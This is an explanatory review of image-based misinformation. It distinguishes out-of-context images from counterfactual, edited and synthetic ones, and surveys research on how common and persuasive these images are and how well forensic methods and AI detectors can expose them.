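# Out-of-context and counterfactual images as misinformation: how they differ from edited images and how well they can be detected

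## Edited, synthetic, out-of-context and counterfactual images

Image-based misinformation uses a picture to make a false claim believable. The picture may be forged, but often it is genuine. Viewers trust photographs as evidence because they assume the camera recorded something that was there. In *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, a review of image generators and their potential harms, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that staging, darkroom manipulation and misleading captions undermined that assumption long before anyone could generate a picture from a text prompt.

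The easiest of these methods is to post a real, unedited photograph with a false caption. Researchers call the result an out-of-context image. *AMMEBA* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a large survey of fact checks, found that such images belong to the most common type of image manipulation. Other pictures show things that could not exist, such as a man floating in mid-air. Researchers call some of these counterfactual images. People make them as jokes, as art, as test material for computer models and sometimes as hoaxes.

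Everyday speech covers all of this with the word "fake", which runs together three separate matters.

### Three questions about one picture

The first question is how the file was made. It may have come straight from a camera, or it may be an edited image (a photograph whose content someone changed after capture) or a synthetic image (one produced entirely by a generative model). The second question is whether the depicted scene is possible, and the third is whether the claim made with the picture is true. That claim can appear in a caption or in text laid over the picture, or it can be unstated, since a picture posted alone in a news feed implies that the scene happened.

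How a picture was made, whether its scene is possible and whether the claim attached to it is true are separate questions. Dufour and colleagues reproduce a photograph of the Marina Bay Sands resort in Singapore that circulated as "the Tower One Hotel" in Nakuru, Kenya. The scene is possible, since the building exists, but the claim is false. In October 2026, a picture circulated of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in front of a whiteboard plan involving "SPAIN". Its scene is also possible and its claim also false, but the picture was apparently generated by AI. Lead Stories' fact check *FAKE Photo Shows Netanyahu In Front Of Whiteboard Plan* (2026) reports that an online tool traced the file to OpenAI's image generator.

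The same month, an X user posted a picture of American troops shooting "reptilians". Lead Stories reported in *FAKE Image Of U.S. Troops Shooting 'Reptilians' Is NOT Real Photo* (2026) that three detection tools classified it as AI-generated. It differs from the whiteboard picture only in the second answer, because reptilians do not exist. The fourth picture shows Albert Einstein with a smartphone. Designers generated it for WHOOPS!, a collection of images that defy common sense, which Bitton-Guetta, Bitton and colleagues (2023) presented in *Breaking Common Sense*. It is as synthetic and impossible as the reptilian picture, but its makers present it that way, so their claim about it is true.

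The answers constrain one another in a few cases. An unaltered photograph of an event cannot show something impossible, because the event took place. If a scene is impossible, any claim that it happened is false, and we can know this without finding the picture's source. But a possible scene may or may not have occurred.

The origin of a file also doesn't establish whether the claim made with it is true. Wu and colleagues note that a valid provenance credential, a signed record of how software created and changed a file, can document how a picture was made but cannot confirm that the event in it occurred. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and conclude that an event didn't happen because the image of it is fake. Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Of Elderly French Couple Robbed Of Clothing* (2026) dealt with an AI image of a couple in their underwear near masked rioters. The robbery itself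 was unconfirmed, which does not mean it was untrue.

### What the terms mean

An out-of-context image is an authentic image presented with a false claim about what or whom it shows, or where or when it was taken. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) describes the falsehood as lying entirely in the pairing of image and claim. Dufour and colleagues sort such claims by whether they mislead about date, location, identity or circumstance (a celebration described as a riot, for instance), and one caption can mislead in several of these ways. Full Fact's *Video of 2020 market fire in UAE reshared as strike on Israel* (2026) describes a video shared with the wrong year, country and event, and the same definition applies to video as to images.

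Out-of-context images roughly correspond to the "mismatch" category in *MMMMM* (Borenstein, Warren et al., 2026), which merges about a dozen earlier classification schemes into one with 25 mechanisms. Mismatch covers captions that give the wrong time, place, person or event. *MMMMM* classes captions that identify a picture correctly but draw a wrong conclusion from it as "slanted", and these fall outside the definition of an out-of-context image.

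Computer-vision researchers also use "out-of-context" for an object that does not belong in its surroundings, a meaning that does not involve captions. In *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*, Yang, Jordan and colleagues used a generative model to replace one object in each of 97,722 photographs. They counted the new object as out of context if its location, its size or its combination with the objects around it was unreasonable. One of their examples is a tiny zebra on a beach next to a person. Such a picture is an edited image, and possibly a counterfactual one.

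A counterfactual image shows a scene that conflicts with physical law, logic or well-established knowledge, whatever tool produced it. Examples include a person floating in the air, which conflicts with physics, and Einstein with a smartphone, which conflicts only with chronology. *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026) uses the word in nearly this way, for images that contradict physical laws. Classification schemes that researchers built from fact checks tend to have no category for such images. None of the 25 mechanisms in *MMMMM* is defined by whether the scene could exist, although "scientific errors or conspiracies" comes close. This is probably because fact-checkers record what went wrong with a post, and the label "AI-generated" is enough for that purpose.

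Elsewhere in machine learning, "counterfactual" has two other meanings. One is a minimally changed copy of an image, which can show something entirely possible. *CF-VLM* (2025) describes edits that turn a red apple green or make a standing animal lie down and leave everything else unchanged, so that a model learns to attend to the detail.

"Counterfactual" can also describe an explanation of what would have had to be different for a classifier to decide otherwise. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) starts from a picture that a classifier assigns to one class, such as a species of bird, and looks for a region to swap with a region from a picture of another species so that the classifier moves towards the other answer. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) applies the idea to a brain scan in which a classifier missed a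 tumour, and searches for roughly the smallest change to the fewest pixels that would produce the answer "tumour". In what follows, the word has neither of these meanings.

A plausible fabrication is an edited or synthetic image of an event that could have happened but did not. Examples include the whiteboard picture and the picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that circulated as breaking news in 2023. Wu and colleagues list the Pentagon picture alongside synthetic scenes of aircraft landing at a burning Beirut airport. Such images are hard to expose because they show nothing impossible and, if a model generated the whole picture, there is no earlier photograph to find.

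### Hard cases

Definitions like these are hard to apply consistently. *MMMMM* reports that two of its authors independently labelled about 100 posts from Community Notes, the system in which users of X attach corrections to misleading posts. Although they had written the categories themselves, they chose the same mechanism for 65.2% of the posts and the same sub-mechanism for 56.8%.

A real photograph of a bizarre event is not a counterfactual image, because the event happened and was therefore possible. The photograph is not misleading if its caption is accurate. Researchers do not always distinguish the strange from the impossible. *RADAR* (2025) introduces a set of "semantic fakes" that violate world knowledge and common sense. The set includes a floating person, but also a man riding a horse on a football field, which is possible. Bitton-Guetta and colleagues mention a widely seen picture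 of the footballers Lionel Messi and Cristiano Ronaldo playing chess, and concede that "weird" is subjective and depends on culture.

One example of a counterfactual image shows a candle burning in a sealed bottle. A photographer could take this picture without faking it, just after sealing the bottle, because the flame would take a short time to run out of oxygen. Some scenes are impossible only if they last, and a still image doesn't show how long a scene lasted.

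Cropping is harder to classify. Someone who crops an honest photograph to mislead removes part of what the camera recorded, and Borenstein and colleagues count this as manipulation by removal, which seems right. Soviet retouchers airbrushed Nikolai Yezhov out of a 1937 photograph with Stalin after Yezhov fell from favour. If he had stood at the edge of the frame, cropping him out would have created the same false impression. A misleading crop is therefore an edited image. For an investigator, though, it resembles an out-of-context image, because every remaining pixel is genuine and exposing the crop means finding the full frame. A crop that removes nothing relevant to the claim leaves the photograph authentic, since otherwise many ordinary newspaper photographs would count as edited.

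With satire, the label has to apply to the post, not the image file. In August 2026, a picture of a father who had put on his wife's clothes to collect his son from school spread as a true story. Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Of Dad Dressed In Wife's Clothes To Pick Up Son* (2026) traced it to an account that labels itself satire, and four detection tools classified it as AI-generated. The picture was a joke on that account, but it became a plausible fabrication when other people shared it as a real event, without altering it.

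In October 2026, an image of Donald Trump in a sauna with five bare-chested men circulated as a White House post, but it came from a satire account, according to Lead Stories' *The White House Did NOT Post Image Of Trump* (2026). Because the false claim concerned who had published the picture, not what it showed, the picture falls outside the definition of an out-of-context image, whatever the origin of the file. It would fall under Dufour and colleagues' broader term "context manipulation", which also covers false claims about an image's origin or nature.

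A synthetic image with a truthful label is not misinformation, even if it shows something impossible. A detector that reports only "synthetic" gives the same output for an honestly labelled image and a hoax. Skoularikis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Humor, Art, or Misinformation?*, collected 9,576 posts with AI-generated images, a third of them satire, a third art and a third misinformation. One post paired a picture of a carved stone with the text "Ancient stone in Antarctica. Nobody's talking about it. I wonder why." They note that the image's purpose would be ambiguous without the text. The best model they trained to tell the three kinds apart, using both image and text, was right 71.6% of the time.

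A film still presented as a war photograph is an out-of-context image, because the still is an authentic record of actors on a set but the caption is false about what it shows. If the studio had added explosions by computer, the still would be an edited image, and the caption would be just as false. Borenstein and colleagues classify such scenes differently, treating "staged" as a kind of fake image. This category is among their least reliable. When they had a model label posts automatically, fewer than 60% of its "staged" labels were correct when checked, compared with more than 90% of its labels for manipulation by removal. Dufour and colleagues mention a related deception, in which someone passes off fan art as an authentic still from a popular franchise.

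A scissors-and-glue collage of an impossible scene is counterfactual, because the definition depends on the scene and not the tool. (WHOOPS! would have rejected it, since its rules admitted only synthetic images.) An unaltered photograph of the collage doesn't break the rule that such photographs cannot show an impossible event, because the camera recorded only paper. The impossible scene is the one that the paper represents. *AMMEBA* reproduces a similar case, a photograph of a chickadee figurine that circulated as "the smallest bird in the world". The photograph showed the figurine accurately, but the caption falsely presented it as a real bird.

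A poster can also call a genuine photograph fake, which Borenstein and colleagues label "deny authenticity", so the false claim is about the first question itself. A single post can combine several cases. Full Fact's *Compilation video shared of 'US strikes on Iran'* (2026) examines a video that mixed real clips from Lebanon and Gaza with fake content. No single label fits the video, so the three questions have to be answered separately for each clip.

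### How a computer compares a picture with words

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel, and a caption as a string of characters, so a program can't compare the two directly. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text together and outputs text or a score. It makes them comparable by converting both into vectors, which are fixed-length lists of numbers.

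*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on vision-language models (VLMs), divides a typical VLM into three parts. The first, a visual encoder, cuts the image into small squares, often 16 by 16 pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 squares. It converts each square into a vector, then adjusts each vector based on the others, so a patch of plain blue can represent sky in one image and water in another. The second part, a language model, splits the text into words or pieces of words and processes them in a similar way. The third part is a connection that lets the language model use the image's vectors as it writes its answer one piece at a time. Each piece depends on the image, the question and what the model has already written.

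The vectors have no meaning before training. One influential training method is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They collected 400 million pictures from the internet, each with its accompanying text. CLIP has one encoder for pictures and one for text, and each turns its input into a single vector. Training goes through the pairs in batches. A batch of N pairs allows N × N combinations of a picture with a text, of which only N are real pairs. Training adjusts both encoders so that the vectors of the real pairs point in similar directions and those of the other N² − N combinations do not. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch had more than a billion mismatched combinations.

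The measure of "similar direction" is cosine similarity. For two vectors u and v it is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and |u| is the length of u. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose, with vectors of only two numbers, that a picture has the vector (0.6, 0.8). A caption at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 against it, and a caption at (0.8, −0.6) scores 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. (All three vectors have length 1, so the division drops out.)

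CLIP learns which words tend to accompany which pictures, and its training does not take into account whether the words are true.

### How to score a check

Suppose that someone runs an automatic check on 1,000 images, of which 100 are misleading and 900 are sound. The counts below are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading images | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound images | 90 | 810 | 900 |
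| All images | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The hit rate, which research papers usually call recall, is the share of misleading (or impossible) images that the check flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound images that it wrongly flags, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged images that are actually misleading (or impossible), here 80 of 170, or 47%. More than half of the check's flags are therefore wrong, despite its fairly high hit rate and fairly low false-alarm rate.

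Accuracy, the share of all images that the check gets right, does not show this. It is 89% here, but a check that never flagged anything would reach 90%.

F1 combines precision and hit rate into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × hit rate / (precision + hit rate).

In the example, F1 is 59%, while the ordinary average of precision and recall would be 64%. F1 is closer to the lower of precision and recall, so a check can't score well if either is low. F1 doesn't count the 810 images that the check correctly did not flag.

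Precision and F1 also depend on the mix of images. If the same check, with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, ran on 500 misleading and 500 sound images, it would flag 400 of the misleading images and 50 of the sound ones. Precision would rise to 89% and F1 to 84%. Test sets with equal halves are common. One WHOOPS! task, for example, pairs 100 weird images with 100 normal ones. A score from such a set is a poor guide to precision on a news feed where most pictures are sound.

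Yang and colleagues faced this kind of trade-off when building their collection. They needed a program to check whether the generative model had drawn the new object, and they tested several on 1,000 images that people had already labelled. One had a precision of 96.14% but a hit rate of only 38.66%, for an F1 of 55.14%. Another had slightly lower precision (93.78%) but a hit rate of 67.86%, for an F1 of 78.75%. They chose the second because the first would have discarded most of the good images.

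## How real photographs are made to support false claims

People use real photographs to support false claims about when or where they were taken, who or what they show, the circumstances of an event, or who made them. *Multilingual MultiModal Misinformation* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2026) applied its scheme of 25 mechanisms to posts on X and found that captions with the wrong place, time or event were disproportionately common in posts about armed conflict. This is probably because people want pictures of a new war before many exist, and pictures of older wars look similar.

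### What a caption can falsify

The date is the easiest detail to falsify, because everything else in the caption can be true. In 2025 an X user posted a photograph of a Houthi military parade from September 2023 with the words "Yemen is READY!". The same thing happened on a larger scale after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026. Tal Hagin, an analyst in Israel who compiles false posts, told the fact-checking site PolitiFact that he had seen people recycle footage of Iranian missile strikes on Israel from April 2024, October 2024 and June 2025 as if it were new (Tuquero, 2026, *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation*). That footage does show Iranian strikes on Israel, so nothing in it conflicts with the caption.

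Images that are given a false location are often given a false date too. X users linked a video of a 2015 explosion at a chemical warehouse in Tianjin, China, to the Iran war. EDMO's *Crises in the USA, Venezuela, Greenland and Iran fuel disinformation in Europe* (2026), a monthly brief from a network of European fact-checkers, describes videos of incidents in Greece in November 2025 that circulated as footage of the protests in Iran that winter. It also describes an old video that supposedly showed Venezuelans celebrating after an American operation captured their president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026.

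False claims can misidentify objects in a photograph as well as people. One post that Borenstein and colleagues collected reported that Pakistan had shot down an Indian Rafale fighter jet near Bahawalpur. The photograph showed a MiG-29 that had crashed in the Indian state of Rajasthan in September 2024. The aircraft did belong to the Indian air force, but the post got its type wrong, along with the date, country and cause of the crash.

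A caption can also name the right people but misdescribe what they are doing. During the Iran war, an X user posted a photograph of soldiers with their guns drawn and claimed that the Lebanese army and Hezbollah had captured several towns in northern Israel. Tuquero explains that the picture showed Hezbollah members in a military exercise and that Reuters had uploaded it in May 2023. Dufour and colleagues give a harmless example, a photograph of a petrol station's price display that circulated as a record of real prices when the display was in testing mode.

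Finally, people make false claims about who or what produced a picture. One X account accused *The New York Times* of publishing an AI-generated image of crowds in Tehran after Iran named its new supreme leader, but a photojournalist had taken it. Others post fabricated, altered or out-of-context material so that it appears to come from a reputable source, which *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword* (Vaccari, 2025) calls "deceptive source misattribution". Claims about authorship alone fall outside the definition of an out-of-context image, but Dufour and colleagues count them as context manipulation, which affects their totals.

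### Captions inside the picture

Many false captions are overlaid as text on the image itself. Dufour and colleagues call such pictures "self-contextualizing images." In one of their examples, the text labels the picture as an architectural view of the Ram Mandir, a Hindu temple then under construction in India, but the building shown is a different temple, in Mayapur, West Bengal.

The overlaid text changes some pixels, but no viewer would mistake it for part of the original scene, and the photograph beneath it can be entirely authentic. The format also spreads easily because anyone who reposts a self-contextualizing image automatically passes on the claim, without having to repeat a separate caption. Since the text of the post may contain no claim, a program that compares pictures with captions first has to read the words off the picture.

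Dufour and colleagues were surprised to find that self-contextualizing images made up most of the context manipulations in their survey. They warn that the category was broad and the figure may be inflated. One image they included pairs a portrait of a judge, Janice Rogers Brown, with text claiming that Joe Biden blocked a Black woman's nomination to the US Supreme Court. The text doesn't name the woman, so readers have to infer that she is Brown. (Brown was considered for the court but never nominated.) The falsehood is mostly in the text, and the portrait adds little.

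### The AMMEBA survey

The best-known figures on how common these practices are come from *AMMEBA*, for which Dufour and colleagues analysed the claims in 135,838 English-language fact checks. Most of the fact checks were from after 2016, though some went back to the 1990s. Between November 2021 and November 2023, 83 trained raters in India and the United States recorded what kind of media each claim depended on. They had to accept the fact check as true, whatever their own opinions.

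About 80% of the claims relied on a picture, video or audio clip. The detailed manipulation labels cover a much smaller set, because raters could assign them only if the original post was still accessible and contained an image. They labelled 32,320 claim-image pairs from claims that used one image and 14,282 from claims that used several.

Raters could choose from three main categories, and an image could belong to more than one:

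- Content manipulation, in which someone altered or generated the picture itself.
- Context manipulation, in which someone made a false claim about the picture.
- Text-based images, in which the picture is only a vehicle for written claims.

Context manipulation was the most common of the three types at every point with enough data, followed by text-based images and then content manipulation. This order matches the effort each takes, since a false caption requires no image editing. AI-generated images were rare until the spring of 2023, when they increased sharply, but context manipulations still made up a majority when data collection ended that November.

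Smaller studies from the same period found a similar pattern. After Iran attacked US bases in Iraq in January 2020, the BuzzFeed reporter Jane Lytvynenko documented 22 false rumours, 12 of which were out-of-context photographs or video, according to Medical Xpress (2020). *Beyond (Mis)Representation* examined about 100 pieces of misinformation about COVID-19. In 35% of them, an unedited image or video had a false description, while fact-checkers had identified only about 10% as manipulated.

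The subtypes in *AMMEBA* are less informative than the main categories. Raters could mark a context manipulation as misleading about date, location, identity or circumstance, but about 40% fitted none of these. Dufour and colleagues attribute this to strict criteria and a broad definition of context. For example, naming the wrong creator of a picture counted as a context manipulation but not an identity manipulation, because the creator isn't in the picture. The survey therefore supports the claim that false context was the leading method, but not that all of these images were out-of-context images in the narrower sense.

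The survey is also subject to a selection effect because it covers only what fact-checkers chose to check. Dufour and colleagues think fact checks are a reasonable sample, roughly in proportion to the harm or reach of the claims. But their data shows that fact-checkers' attention can shift quickly. The average number of fact checks per image, which they call the "Hype Index", jumped for AI-generated images in early 2023, around the time a synthetic picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket went viral, and soon fell back. They removed duplicates from the main counts so that such images would not be counted repeatedly, but they could not correct for images that nobody checked. The most harmful posts may also be missing, since platforms are more likely to have deleted them before a rater could look.

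### What has changed since 2023

The closest thing to a successor is the work by Borenstein and colleagues on Community Notes. They collected 26,979 posts with images from January 2021 to January 2026. The posts were in seven languages, though nearly 59% were in English. Qwen3.5 27B, a vision-language model, assigned the labels.

"Slanted" images, which are correctly identified but used to support a wrong conclusion, were the most common, with more than 7,000 posts. One post claimed that DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, was banned on all Apple and Google devices, but the attached news screenshot was about app stores in Italy and some other countries. Decorative images, which play no part in the deception, came second, and mismatches, the category closest to out-of-context images, came third. Fake images were about as common as manipulated ones. Within those two groups, AI-generated images were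 more common than any kind of manipulation except altered text.

Two of the researchers checked a sample of the model's labels and judged 79.3% of them correct. The sample included up to 20 English posts for each label, which gave rare labels about as much weight as common ones, so the figure doesn't measure accuracy across the whole collection. In a separate comparison, the model chose the same mechanism as a human annotator 49.1% of the time, while two human annotators agreed with each other 65.2% of the time. The labels are good enough to identify the large categories, but I would not put much weight on small differences between categories.

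To test whether the change in the most common category came only from the new scheme, Borenstein and colleagues ran the same model on 3,629 *AMMEBA* items from March 2022 to October 2023. Mismatches were the most common category there, and AI-generated images were rarer than on Community Notes, so the scheme alone doesn't explain the difference. But besides covering different dates, the *AMMEBA* items were chosen by professional fact-checkers rather than X users, and the sample left out images that played no active part in the deception. The model also found only 72% of the mismatches that *AMMEBA*'s human raters had marked. If it missed a similar share on Community Notes, mismatches are more common there than its labels suggest.

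The ranking also varies by language. Slanted images were unusually common in Japanese posts, and many of these were pseudoscientific earthquake predictions. Portuguese posts had more decorative images, apparently because many of them concerned sport and celebrities.

Results differ again in studies of what appears in people's feeds. *Visual Misinformation and Election Campaigns* (Anstead and Cammaerts, 2025) covers the 2024 elections in Belgium, France, the United Kingdom and the United States. Research assistants set up dummy social media accounts, followed prominent users on the left or the right, and saved any visual misinformation that appeared. Of the 402 items they gathered, 49% were AI-generated and 23% were doctored images. The study gives no separate figure for miscaptioned photographs, and the remaining items can't be used as one because its definition of visual misinformation also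 covered misleading graphs and misleadingly edited video.

This collection method probably over-represents AI-generated images, because an assistant scrolling through a feed can often recognise one on sight, while a real photograph with the wrong date looks like any other news photograph. Many items were also not serious attempts to deceive. 39% were satirical or humorous, and the coders judged 60% not credible. In the American sample, however, AI-generated items were more credible than the rest.

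Fact-checkers are covering more AI-generated material. In January 2026, 325 of the 1,633 articles from EDMO's network (20%) dealt with content created or manipulated with AI, a record at the time. The Brazilian fact-checking agency Lupa searched for AI-related fact checks in at least ten languages and found 160 from 2023, 578 from 2025 and 205 from the first three months of 2026 (Ferreira, 2026, *AI accelerates misinformation, threatens democracies, survey warns*).

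Neither organisation reports how many out-of-context images its fact-checkers handled. EDMO lists four false stories as the most widespread in January 2026 and describes the videos and images that made up three of them as "AI or out of context", without separating the two. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, from September 2026, still calls out-of-context misinformation the largest category of visual misinformation that fact-checkers handle, but cites earlier work for this and adds no new count.

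AI-generated images have clearly gone from a rarity to a substantial part of fact-checkers' work. Out-of-context images have not necessarily become less common, since four-fifths of fact-checking articles are about something other than AI. The percentages also can't be read as a trend, because *AMMEBA*'s manipulation figures are shares of image–claim pairs, EDMO's are shares of all fact-checking articles (including those about text), and the election study's are shares of the content that appeared on a few dummy accounts.

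### Whether these images persuade people

A picture can make a statement more believable even if it proves nothing. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* describes experiments by Newman and colleagues in which people judged trivia statements true more often if they came with a picture of their subject. One statement was that macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches, which a picture of the nuts does nothing to support. Psychologists call the effect of such pictures "truthiness", and it may explain why so many misleading posts include decorative images.

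Some evidence suggests that pictures also make political falsehoods more believable. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a research review, cites an experiment in which people found false text more credible with a doctored photograph than without one. But unlike a doctored photograph, which can show the false event itself, an out-of-context photograph usually needs a caption to make the false claim.

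Hameleers and colleagues tested out-of-context material more directly in *How persuasive are political cheapfakes disseminated via social media?* (2025). A cheapfake is deceptive media made without AI, including real footage in a false context. In two online experiments, with 874 and 733 participants, edited-video cheapfakes were no more credible than disinformation in text or still images. Disinformation could lower support for the politician it attacked, but richer media did not lower it further. Endorsements from other users mattered more, and cheapfakes with these endorsements could mislead people. Two earlier experiments, reported in *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation* (Hameleers, 2024), also found that audiovisual form did not make disinformation more credible.

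Whether an out-of-context video makes a false story more credible seems to depend on the story's topic. Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, showed 982 American adults false news articles with text alone, an AI-generated image or a real video out of context. One article claimed that a missile had struck flight MH370, the airliner that disappeared in 2014, and the format made no difference to its credibility. The other reported an invented peace deal between Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and participants found it more credible with the out-of-context video than with text alone. One possible reason is that plausible footage of the two presidents is easy to find, while no footage of the airliner's disappearance exists.

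Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, compared a false caption with other ways of falsifying the same video. They showed each of 802 Austrians one of four versions of a clip of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, discussing Christian values. One version had an accurate caption. The other three had a caption claiming that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine. Of these three, one left the video untouched, another added real audio from a different interview, and the third was a deepfake in which she appeared to say that Christian refugees were particularly welcome. Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7.

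| Version of the video | Credibility of the post | Belief that she favours Christian refugees | View of her integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched, accurate caption | 3.78 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Untouched, false caption | 3.36 | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Cheapfake | 3.28 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake | 2.73 | 4.01 | 3.54 |

(The paper prints the deepfake's credibility as 2.37, but its confidence intervals and overall average fit only 2.73.)

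People who saw the deepfake or the cheapfake believed the false claim more than people who saw the accurate post, even though the deepfake was the least credible version. The size of such a difference can be expressed as Cohen's d, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Compared with the accurate post, d for belief in the claim was 0.44 for the cheapfake and 0.30 for the deepfake. It was 0.23 for the untouched video with a false caption, which was not statistically significant. The false caption also had no significant effect on views of von der Leyen's integrity.

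This is weak evidence that false captions don't work. With about 200 people per version, an experiment will often miss an effect as small as 0.23. The video may also have undermined the caption, because viewers could hear that von der Leyen never said what the caption claimed. A still photograph of a military exercise has no speech to contradict its caption. Every version also included a video, so the experiment couldn't test whether an out-of-context video persuades more than plain text.

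Dufour and colleagues suggest that context manipulation has stayed popular because it is effective, but the experiments support this only inconsistently. A simpler explanation is that anyone can attach an old photograph to a new claim in seconds, so the method would remain popular even if it persuaded people no better than text.

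## What pixel-level forensics can and cannot show

Pixel-level forensics looks for traces that a camera, editing program or generative model leaves in the image data. These traces can help show how a file was made, but not whether its caption is true, and ordinary sharing weakens most of them.

### Sensor noise

Small manufacturing flaws make each pixel in a camera sensor read slightly too bright or too dark, by a constant proportion. The pattern of these errors, called photo response non-uniformity (PRNU), is unique to each sensor and works as its fingerprint.

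To estimate the fingerprint, an examiner takes several photographs from one camera and runs a noise-removal program on each. The part that the program removes contains the fingerprint, mixed with random noise. If D is a cleaned photograph and R is what the program removed from it, the estimate for each pixel is

K = Σ(R × D) / Σ(D²),

where the sums run over all the photographs. Random noise differs from one photograph to the next and largely cancels out, but the fingerprint doesn't.

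The examiner then extracts the noise from the questioned image and measures its correlation with the fingerprint, both with the two aligned and with one shifted against the other. The usual score is the squared correlation when aligned divided by the average squared correlation at other shifts. A true match should produce a high value only when the two are aligned. *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern* (2025) gives a hit rate of 97.6% and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for a threshold of 60.

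Modern phones make this less reliable because their software adds patterns that many phones share. Apple's portrait mode adds a pattern that correlates more strongly than the individual phone's fingerprint. *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (2025) describes patterns in several Galaxy models that also cause false matches.

Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026), in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, tested the method on 1,200 photographs from 30 recent Google, Samsung and Apple phones. They compared each phone only with others of the same model and software version. With thresholds that allowed 5% false alarms, the standard score detected between 11.2% and 52.5% of true matches, depending on the model and version. When they subtracted each image's average score against the other phones in its group, which removes much of the shared pattern, the detection rates rose to between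 44.0% and 93.8%. The fingerprint seems to survive phone processing, but the new score isn't ready for casework, because it assumes that the right phone is among the candidates and was tested on groups of no more than six phones.

Even a perfect fingerprint match identifies only the camera. The fingerprint stays constant over time, so it can't distinguish a photograph of this year's war from one the same phone took three years ago.

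### Compression history

JPEG, the most common image format, splits a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 patterns, from flat colour to fine detail. It then divides the amount of each pattern by a fixed step and rounds the result to a whole number. Larger steps make the file smaller but lose more detail.

*Tamper-evident Image using JPEG Fixed Points* (2025) explains that many forensic methods rely on double compression, which happens when someone edits a JPEG and saves it again. Suppose the first save used a step of 5 for some pattern. The amounts in the file are then multiples of 5, such as 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. If the second save uses a step of 3, dividing by 3 and rounding turns these into 0, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8. The values 1, 4 and 6 never occur, so a chart of how often each value appears has gaps at regular intervals. An area pasted in from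 elsewhere may lack those gaps. *Dual JPEG Compatibility* (2024) describes methods that map the forged area by testing each block separately.

Double compression is not evidence of deception, however, because uploading an unedited JPEG to a platform that compresses it again produces the same gaps. Strong compression also leaves little evidence to measure, because it rounds nearly all the fine-detail values to zero. *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?* (2024) notes that a strong second compression can cancel the traces of the first.

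Error level analysis, a simpler and popular technique, saves the image again at a fixed quality and displays the difference between the two versions, which is meant to make edited areas stand out. The result is unreliable if the examiner doesn't know the original quality setting, according to *Format-Controlled Multi-Scale JPEG Compression Response Analysis for Image-Level Forgery Screening* (2026).

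### Frequency patterns and decoder traces

A picture can also be described as a sum of waves, broad ones for large shapes and narrow ones for fine detail. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), an early kind of image generator, enlarge a small grid of numbers into a full picture, which leaves regular peaks in the strength of these waves. Kachwala, Singh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Prefill-Guided Thinking for zero-shot detection of AI-generated images* that detectors built to find those peaks worked well on early GANs but miss the different patterns that newer diffusion models leave.

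Many diffusion models first produce a compressed version of an image, which a program called a decoder turns into pixels. The decoder is half of an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress and restore images. An image that came out of a decoder should change very little if an examiner compresses and restores it again, while a photograph should change more. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) tested this on several versions of the Stable Diffusion generator. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test caught 94–100% of generated images when it used the exact decoder that had produced them, but only 7–42% when it used a nearly identical version. An examiner therefore needs the right decoder, which may be impossible to get if the company behind the generator hasn't published it.

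The trace is also fragile. Pandey trained detectors to recognise it, but their scores fell by 19–27 percentage points when images were either resized once and resaved as JPEGs or mildly blurred.

### Classifiers trained on generated images

Researchers can train a neural network on thousands of images labelled "real" or "generated" instead of choosing a trace in advance. The network learns whatever features separate the two groups, and these may have nothing to do with generation. In Chameleon, a widely used test set, Pandey found that every real image is 500 pixels wide, while only one of the 11,170 generated images is. A program could classify nearly every image correctly by measuring its width. Width is a shortcut here, meaning a cue that predicts the label in a test set but is not the property the test should measure.

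A detector that works on synthetic images may be almost useless on edited ones. *Rethinking VLMs for Image Forgery Detection and Localization* (Guo, Cui and Hong, 2026) lists results for several detectors on a collection that contains both. Gram-Net recognised 94% of the synthetic images but only 1% of the edited ones, and LNP recognised 92% and 3%. A specialised model that Guo and colleagues trained on the same collection recognised 99.4% of the edited images, so the task is possible when the training examples resemble the test images.

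A general vision-language model may overlook edits. CLIP gave a cosine similarity of 0.963 between a photograph of a cat and an edited version with a different cat. CLIP is trained to match pictures with descriptions, and "a cat" describes both.

Another weakness is that many detectors depend on fine detail across the whole picture, even if only part of it is generated. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) tested Sightengine, a commercial detector, on images with the natural fine detail of the background restored. Sightengine's hit rate was only 12%, compared with 68% after ordinary JPEG compression.

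### Sharing, screenshots and photographs of screens

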